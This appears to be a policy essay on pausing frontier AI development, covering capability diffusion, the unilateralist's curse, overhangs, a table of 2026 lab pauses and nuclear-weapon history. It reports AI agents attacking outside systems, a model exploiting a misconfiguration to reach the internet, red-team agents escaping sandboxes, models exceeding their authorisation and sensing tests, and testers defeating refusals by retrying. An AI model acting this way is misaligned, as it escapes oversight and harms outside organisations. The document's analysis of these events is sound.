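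Rivals can also train on a model's answers. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model, scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics competition for school students. Of two smaller models trained on R1's answers, the one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Ho estimates that this kind of copying can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

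Labs have started hiding their models' reasoning to make the models harder to copy. ChinaTalk reports that, according to OpenAI, its testers' success rate at extracting the hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved dramatically when they trained on these reconstructions.

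Open-weight models spread abilities most widely. In the newest measurements of how far they trail closed models, the engineer Sebastian Raschka compares each one with the earliest closed model that scored at least as well. Most were two to six months behind on the day of release, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a summary of his work up to 3 December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 only 64 days after Fable's release. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, 93 days after Fable 5.1 came out.

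Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May. In September, Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla is a nonprofit that campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's. The true gap may be larger, because developers can tune models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag could be nearly eight months.

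The lag matters most for abilities that criminals could use. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In mid-2026, the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

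If a lab stopped after releasing a model, anyone with enough hardware might have a comparable model within about six months. But copying mainly helps developers catch up, so they would have to make their own discoveries to get past the lab that stopped.

### One optimist is enough

The more developers there are who could take a dangerous step, the more likely it is that one of them will. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem "the unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. They imagined several well-meaning people, any of whom could take an action that affects everybody, such as scientists who have accidentally created a dangerous virus and could each publish the details. Each person judges whether the action would help, and each judgment contains some error. Since the action happens if even one person takes it, the person whose error is most optimistic decides for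 all of them.

If *n* developers decide independently and each has a probability *p* of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If ten developers decide independently and each is 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore about 65%.

The errors don't have to be large. Suppose a new model would do harm, and each developer's estimate of its value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation equal to that harm. One developer would wrongly judge the model beneficial 16% of the time. With ten developers, at least one would make that mistake 82% of the time. If the model would do good, having more developers makes it more likely that someone builds it.

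When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* ranked eight labs by the performance of their best models, five American and three Chinese. If each of eight developers has a 10% chance of going ahead (*p* = 10%), the chance that at least one does is 57%. If one of them drops out for good, that chance falls only to 52%. For a 90% chance that all eight hold back, each would need an almost 99% chance of holding back.

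Real developers don't decide independently, however. They read the same research, hear about the same accidents and raise money from similar investors, so they tend to be optimistic or worried at the same time. Suppose half the time the news is alarming and each of ten developers has a 2% chance of going ahead, while half the time it is reassuring and each has an 18% chance. The average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 65% to 52%. If all ten always made the same choice, that chance would be 10%.

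Labs also react to each other. Because they fear falling behind, one optimistic developer can prompt several others to go ahead when they would otherwise have waited. A lab that stops could persuade others to stop too, or leave them a bigger market to compete for. Labs also differ in how cautious they are. If nine developers would never take a given step and the tenth is 90% likely to, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 90%.

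Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should treat the others' reluctance as evidence that they may be wrong, and sometimes defer to the group. That is good advice for someone who shares the group's goals. A lab that expects to profit by going ahead may be mistaken about the danger, but it may also understand the danger and have decided that the profit is worth it, a problem that deference wouldn't fix.

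### When AI does part of the research

Normally, progress slows if enough skilled people refuse to work on something. AI weakens this check if it can do part of their work. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. OpenAI's figures for its agents' research tasks and METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic are consistent with his account.

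According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI staff contributing to Codex, the company's programming tool, added very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. The increase seems to come from AI's help, but more code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally better models.

Whether this process could run away depends on what researchers call the returns to software research, *r*. Doubling the total amount of research ever done multiplies training efficiency by 2ʳ. Now imagine that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research it does each month. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before:

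| Returns to research | If the first doubling takes 6 months, the next three take |
|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 12, 24 and 48 months |
| *r* = 1 | 6, 6 and 6 months |
| *r* = 2 | 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months |

Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's Ho thinks many of them contain two errors with opposite effects. They assume that efficiency only triples each year, which makes them too low, and they credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, which makes them too high. He leans toward thinking that a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion, but he puts about a 15% chance on something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year of automating AI research. Phil Trammell, also writing for Epoch, says the need for millions of AI researchers to divide up their work and combine the results could also slow progress.

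Even a much milder speed-up would leave less time to decide on a stop. Gan models an 18-month takeoff in which AI research becomes ten times as productive. The labs need about 15 months to get halfway to AI that surpasses human scientists, but only about 3 months for the second half. Gan puts three quarters of the danger in those last 3 months. He assumed these numbers to illustrate a scenario. In that scenario, a government that started a six-month inquiry at the halfway point would finish it three months after the takeoff was over.

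### Would a pause end in a jump?

Some people think a pause would make things worse, because factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep improving their methods while labs waited. When the pause ended, labs could use all of this at once, and AI would jump ahead instead of improving in steps that people can study. This unused potential is called an overhang. OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* used the idea to argue that building AGI sooner would probably make the later stages slower, because there would be fewer spare chips. A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production. That expansion would leave even more spare chips in any later pause.

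The size of the jump depends on what continues during the pause. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months whatever a lab does, so it would quadruple in a year. If training efficiency also tripled, a lab could start its next run with the equivalent of twelve times as much compute:

| What continues during a one-year pause in large training runs | Increase available at the end |
|---|---|
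| Chip building and research on methods | 12 times |
| Chip building only | 4 times |
| Research on methods only | 3 times |
| Neither | None |

The table also includes the reply that a pause could cover chips and research as well as training runs. A broader pause would be harder to agree on and to check, but pausing doesn't have to lead to the jump. Chip production might also slow without a rule, since investors who expected no new models for a year would probably order fewer chips. For now, chip production is growing very fast. Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

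Methods may not accumulate during a pause as easily as chips do. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A lab coming out of a pause would have many ideas that looked good at small scale, but would still need large experiments to find out which ones worked. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the related point that past methods would have seemed to improve much less if compute hadn't been growing.

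There is also evidence on the other side. Ho notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Methods can therefore improve without record-sized training runs, though the labs still used a lot of compute for experiments during that time. The AI industry has never paused as a whole, so nobody has seen how large an overhang would be or how quickly labs could use it.

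Even a full overhang would only return the field to roughly where it would have been without the pause. Pausing would therefore do more harm than good only if the jump added more danger, compared with the same progress in steps, than the extra time removed. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But the model includes no extra danger from the jump itself, so it can't settle whether that danger would outweigh the benefit of the extra time. If jumps are dangerous, a rule could also end the pause gradually by limiting how much bigger each training run may be than the last.

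An overhang helps a lab that pauses alone. The lab can collect its new chips and read its rivals' papers while it waits, so it loses less ground than the length of the pause suggests. Gan finds that halving a lab's research share lengthens its takeoff from 18 months to only 22, partly because the lab reaches the later stages with more compute.

### Why the frontier leaks less

Repeating last year's best model is much easier than building next year's, because a level of ability gets cheaper to reach once somebody has reached it, while the next level keeps getting more expensive. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If efficiency also triples each year, the leaders gain the equivalent of fifteen times as much compute annually, while a developer with a fixed budget gains the equivalent of only three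 times as much.

Epoch AI's Ho doubts that clever methods and copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A developer that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the rival would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more of their compute on experiments than on final training runs, so imitation hasn't removed their need to use compute for research.

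Money can't close the gap quickly either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. A data centre with a million of these chips needs more than a gigawatt of electricity, roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces. Skilled people are scarce too. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. If AI takes over more of the research, the labs with the most chips will be able to run the most AI systems as researchers, which could widen their lead.

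Even a model that anyone can download may be hard to use. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla describes for running it needs at least 64 AI chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top model in Mozilla's comparison, so the four-month lag applies mainly to people with access to a data centre. Some developers are also becoming less open. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, Meta published the parameters of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to publish those of Llama 3.1 and kept its later model Muse Spark closed.

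If one leading lab stopped, two or three others with similar resources would probably match its next model, at most a few months later than it would have built it. If every lab with that much compute stopped, the remaining developers would catch up with today's models and then have to make their own discoveries with far fewer chips. The formula for the unilateralist's curse gives a rough idea of the difference. Perhaps four developers could attempt the next record-sized run, while thirty could repeat one from a year or two ago. If each had an independent 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so is 34% for the record run and 96% for the older one.

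## What happened when developers promised or tried to slow down

Labs have stopped parts of their own work and promised to stop under certain conditions, but no stop has yet covered every lab that could attempt a record-sized training run. Most of these efforts date from 2026. Several involved reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a lab gives a model tasks and rewards successful attempts.

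| Attempt | What stopped | What went on | How long | Who could check | Cost to the developer | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Nothing | All training | Signers asked for at least six months | Nobody | None | No leading lab agreed |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, September 2023 | Nothing, as far as outsiders know | All training | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 | Mainly Anthropic | None known | OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies |
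| Holding back Claude Mythos, 2026 | General release | Use by selected partners | February to June | Partners could test the model | Part of a lead of several months, according to Amodei | Meta released a model the day after the announcement |
| OpenAI's August slowdown | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest planned run | Smaller runs, other research, products | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | OpenAI | "Great cost", with no figure | Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down |
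| Anthropic's August pause | Riskier reinforcement learning, outside cyber tests | Other training, product releases | Several weeks | Anthropic | No figure | OpenAI was slowing down too |
| Lab heads' support for pacing, September | Nothing directly | All training | No dates | Nobody | None directly | Four labs' leaders agreed, and releases continued |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and tool use by its most capable models | Security tests | 11 days | OpenAI | "Real competitive cost", with no figure | Anthropic and Google launched models |
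| GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Work on GPT-6.2 | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December | OpenAI | A lost launch | Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research, product releases | At least six weeks, November to January | Anthropic | Six weeks of its lead | Google launched Gemini 4 Neon |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to improve the next | Safety and security research with the new model | 14 days per model | Anthropic | Probably small | OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit |

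### A letter and a pledge

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signers asked every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable by outsiders, and they wanted governments to impose one if the labs didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elon Musk, who started xAI that March, also signed.

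No leading lab agreed to pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, though he added that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. No lab released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in the next six months, which could have looked like compliance, but Google announced in May that it was already training Gemini. The signers wanted to stop training, which outsiders can't see, and nobody was responsible for checking.

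Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the Guardian that September that many company leaders privately wanted to pause but felt trapped by competition. If he was right, the labs may have been in something like an assurance game, in which each would have paused if it had trusted the others to do the same.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy the same month. In it, the company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The promise was unusual because it didn't depend on what rivals did.

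In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies on published safety plans and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone.

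The argument about rivals is reasonable, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it made the promise. Since then, the time when the company might have to keep the promise had drawn closer. An unconditional promise is most valuable when rivals are close and stopping would hurt the company, but that is also when the company has the strongest reason to withdraw it. Anthropic did withdraw the promise openly, which is better than quietly breaking it later.

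Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their training within six months of a report in the newsletter Transformer headlined "The end of voluntary pauses", so the headline was premature.

### Holding back Claude Mythos

In the month it dropped the pledge, Anthropic already had a model it didn't want to release, Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic first had models of this class in February but made them generally available only in June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them.

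*What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (Romero, 2026) compares this with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI was cautious because it didn't know what people could do with the model. Anthropic had much more definite evidence. It said Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, were to fix such flaws before attackers could find them with their own models.

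Outsiders could check this case better than most of the others. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that he believed the company because it had publicly identified many bugs and persuaded some of the world's largest technology firms to cooperate, and because a false claim would quickly have backfired. The size of the danger was harder to judge. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed out that Anthropic hadn't reported how often Mythos raised false alarms or compared it with the usual tools for finding bugs.

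Amodei wrote in October that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) suggests that a shortage of compute probably also influenced the decision to wait, because Anthropic was already having trouble serving its existing customers. If it couldn't have supplied Mythos to everyone who wanted it, it may have given up less by waiting than Amodei's statement implies.

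Meta released its Muse Spark model on 8 April, a day after Anthropic announced Mythos. The timing isn't evidence that Meta took advantage of Anthropic's restraint, because Meta must have prepared the launch earlier and the model ranked only fourth on Artificial Analysis's index. How soon others had the same ability is a better measure of what the delay achieved. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The partners therefore had about six months after the Mythos announcement to fix flaws, and Mythos was already on general sale for the last few of those months.

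The restriction wasn't airtight either. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

### Two labs stop some training in August

OpenAI's first pause followed an accident in July, when its agents attacked another company's systems during a test. Early evidence also suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives these two developments as the reasons the company "temporarily slowed the pace" of scaling up its models.

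OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. Much of its internal work with Astra stopped until new security requirements were met. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that other research and work on customer products also continued.

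OpenAI wouldn't tell the Guardian when the slowdown had begun or when it would end, The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами* reports. Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, who leads the company's safety work, as saying it was "very far from everything running back to normal." But OpenAI's own figures, given in another Fortune (2026) report in September, show that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August. That number includes experiments of every size and purpose, so it is consistent with the pause. It shows that a lab can stop its most visible training runs while its researchers run experiments at a record rate.

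The company said that it had "incurred great cost". The only figure it gave was that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute that work needs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitoring will still need this extra compute after a two-week pause ends and training restarts. It may also be more useful than the pause, because it makes later training safer too.

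Rivals didn't follow immediately. The Next Web reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI with Meta. But on 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. Its models had also got into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began supplying Astra to customers on 3 September.

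The accidents are a better explanation for the pauses than the employees' July letter, since OpenAI named one of the accidents as a reason. Some people in the industry credited the letter, according to Fortune (2026), and it may have made it easier for managers to act. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events."

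### September: an agreement, a pause and a shelved model

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 11 September 2026) reports that Altman talked at a staff meeting about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. OpenAI was short of compute at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

Amodei published his first pacing essay the next morning. Berkowitz reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. Hassabis was the most guarded, writing that the direction was correct but the details needed "working through". No Chinese lab joined them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know the whole thing was a bid to capture the regulators or influence the election.

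The four men had endorsed pacing without agreeing on a speed, a starting date or a training run to postpone, so a lab could carry on as before without breaking its word. Mark Zuckerberg, who hadn't endorsed the essay, suggested a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

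OpenAI did stop again that month, but because of another accident. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped both training its most capable models and using them with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents escaped in several ways, and the company fixed the flaws before ending the pause. One of the flaws was in a compression tool that many websites use, so fixing it helped other organisations too. A short pause can therefore be worthwhile if a lab has specific work to do during it.

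Outside checking was weaker. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed more than three weeks earlier, and few outsiders could have known before then. The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but that the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

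Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This restraint was more expensive because OpenAI had already paid for the model and could have sold it. But GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December, so customers waited no more than about two months for a replacement.

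### Anthropic's winter delay

Anthropic then delayed its next pretraining run, which looks like the kind of proactive measure Roon had asked for. The delay was mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one caused it. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

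The company says it used the time to move dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, and that it is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It also says it set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Moving staff is probably a better sign of seriousness than the January date, because people who build safeguards aren't making the next model more capable.

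The 14-day wait applies after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It doesn't apply to safety and security work. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A 60-day wait would have a much larger effect than a 14-day one because new models arrive so often. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days apart. If it finishes training such models at the same rate, a 14-day wait keeps each one out of capability research for about a fifth of the time before its successor arrives. A 60-day wait would do so for 87% of that time, and a 90-day wait would leave each model out of date before researchers could use it. Researchers would still have older models, so even a long wait would only slow the cycle. A 14-day wait mostly gives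 the company time to notice something wrong.

When Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, it also deliberately kept some abilities that could directly speed up AI research at the level of the earlier Opus 5.5, according to Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026). This limit could matter more than a six-week delay if the main danger is recursive self-improvement. But these models suspect more often than earlier ones that they are being tested, which makes it harder to learn how they behave in real use.

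### What the rivals released

Google launched Gemini 4 Argon around 1 October, less than three weeks after Hassabis endorsed pacing. It released the more powerful Carbon in late October and Neon on 18 November, as Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026) reports. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

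The launch dates can't show that Google sped up while others slowed down. Google would have started preparing these models long before September, since pretraining alone takes weeks or months. The four models also weren't four separate advances, since Neon is a cheaper and faster alternative to Carbon, and Artificial Analysis considered its improvement over Carbon small. Anthropic had likewise trained the models it launched, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, before it delayed the next pretraining run.

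Still, it is fair to conclude that supporting a slower pace in September didn't lead Google or Anthropic to give up their autumn launches. Finding out whether rivals take advantage of a pause would require knowing when they start their next large training runs and how much compute they use, and labs rarely publish either. Any response from rivals to Anthropic's winter delay would appear in models released in 2027.

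The launches also show how hard it is to compare the labs' caution. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because it went beyond its authorisation in tests. Google released Neon, which it says took actions outside its assigned task in 0.09% of cases. Neon may overstep less often than GPT-6.1, or OpenAI may have used harder tests or a stricter standard. Outsiders can't tell which, because Google ran its own tests and nobody has independently verified the results. OpenAI complained of a similar problem in its November statement, saying that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit (2026).

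### Safety pause or strategic retreat?

EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article republished from The Conversation, lists ways the leading labs could benefit from slowing down. A voluntary slowdown could delay stricter laws. Expensive safety standards and tighter limits on chips could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. The labs have spent enormous sums they need to earn back, and good training data and data centres are hard to get. If progress was about to stall anyway, a safety pause would give the labs a convenient public excuse.

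The suggestion about an excuse now looks weak, because the article appeared in mid-September and the November findings from Epoch and METR pointed to faster progress, not a stall. The point about competitors is stronger. Tech Trenches notes that a company that has just raised tens of billions of dollars can afford inspectors and waiting periods, while a lab still trying to reach the frontier would pay for the same overhead with much less money. That is a good reason to design the rules carefully, but a rule that helps the leading companies can still be necessary.

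Tech Trenches also calls the timing suspicious, because Anthropic's warnings in 2026 kept coming close to a product launch or a step toward its stock-market listing, though it admits that it can't prove anyone planned this. Coincidence would be enough to explain the pattern. Between the start of September and the end of November, Anthropic released models on three dates, published its prospectus and listed its shares. About 85% of the days in that period were within ten days of at least one of these events, so a warning published on a random day would probably have looked well timed.

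The objection that outsiders can't verify the delay is harder to answer. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, somebody would blow the whistle. That is plausible at a company where hundreds of employees signed a letter asking for a way to slow down. But if the company called spare weeks in its schedule a safety delay, few employees would know enough about the original plan to object, and there would be no lie for them to expose.

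The labs answer that their restraint has hurt them. In October, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had lost Anthropic money or position, including the four months without a general release of Mythos and biological safeguards so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against it. OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". These claims are believable, because a lab that can't train its best models for eleven days must lose something when its rivals are only a few months behind. But neither company has published an estimate of its losses that outsiders could check, and the losses have been bearable, since both were still at or near the top of the rankings in early December.

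### After the accident or before it

OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's August pause were responses to accidents that surprised the labs, and work restarted within weeks each time. Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra are more encouraging, because in each case the lab found a problem in its own tests and held back a finished model. Anthropic's winter delay is the clearest case of foresight, though the company would have had reason to worry about its security after the summer.

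Stopping before an accident is harder to justify to investors and colleagues than stopping after one, because nobody can point to the damage it prevented. But a lab that waits for an accident has less control over how bad it is. The accidents in 2026 were small enough to repair, and it would be unwise to assume that the first serious one will be too.

None of these stops covered the whole field. The closest came in August, when OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted some of their training at about the same time, apparently without coordinating. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that month that if people want to stay in charge, "it will take more than a unilateral temporary pause" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)).

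Anthropic's promises have changed with its circumstances. In June, four months after dropping its 2023 pledge, it promised to slow down only if every rival did too, which Tech Trenches called a pledge it would never have to keep. The November delay didn't depend on rivals, but Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough to end the delay.

Both companies have also made larger promises. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI said the same day that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Neither company has said what evidence would convince it or who else could decide when to stop. Anthropic's 2023 pledge did tie a pause to tests and specific safeguards, but the company abandoned the pledge without ever publicly using it. Mowshowitz doubts that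 Amodei would recognise when to stop, or would stop if he did.

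## Technologies that were slowed or stopped, and those that were not

Many people who doubt that AI development can be stopped argue from history that people always eventually build whatever they can. Altman assumed this when he proposed OpenAI, and Clune assumes it now.

### What the inevitability claim says

Bostrom (2009) proposed the most careful version of the claim, the "technological completion conjecture", in *The Future of Humanity*. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If nobody funds one line of research, somebody may reach the same capability by another route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort" succeeds.

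Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too hard for people to ever develop. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research in general continues. Supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence hope for the second. The conjecture is not evidence against them, because anyone who accepts it has already assumed that the ban will fail.

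The conjecture also concerns the long run and gives no date, and Bostrom adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it. Someone could accept the conjecture and still support a fifty-year delay. Slowing down would be pointless if a looser claim were true, that whatever can be built will be built soon, no matter what anyone decides.

Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, disputes the looser claim. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that the world "barely pursues any technologies" and that economic pressure to build things is weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year and nobody was trying to stop penicillin. People did eventually develop it, so the example is better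 evidence that technologies can come late than that they can be avoided.

### The atomic bomb after the German threat had gone

The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. In late 1944, an American intelligence team gathered evidence in Strasbourg that Germany had no large bomb project, according to The New York Review of Books. The American project continued after that finding and after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested the first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

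Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked on the atomic bomb with the British team at Los Alamos, left on Christmas Eve 1944. John Holdren's obituary in Science, *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat explains that he had joined to stop Hitler from winning the war with such a weapon. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat also reasoned that if the bomb was taking the Americans so long, the Germans were unlikely to build one first.

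Rotblat wondered why colleagues who had shared his fear of Germany didn't leave the project too. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and put off the debate until peacetime. Some agreed the project should have stopped but were afraid of damaging their careers. Rotblat thought these people together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

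This is one man's memory of private conversations, and shortening a terrible war was a serious reason to stay. But his account explains how a project can continue after its original purpose is gone. By 1944 the project employed more than 100,000 people and had a great deal of what Hughes called momentum. When the German threat ended, most people still had another reason to continue.

Rotblat's departure could not have persuaded anybody, because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted that he not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He said he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. An AI researcher who resigns today can explain why publicly, as Coxon did.

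### The hydrogen bomb after the scientists said no

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and some American scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, the "Super". The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists under Oppenheimer who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, discussed the idea in late October. None of the eight members present supported it.

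The committee gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but objected that the bomb's power had no limit and that using it would mean slaughtering civilians. Six members wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to make the same pledge, and thought that outsiders could probably detect a test by any country that broke it. The six replied to the argument that the Soviets might build one anyway by saying that an American programme wouldn't deter them and that America's atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. As a substitute, the committee's report recommended more work on atomic weapons for battlefield use and urgent studies of how to produce more material for atomic bombs.

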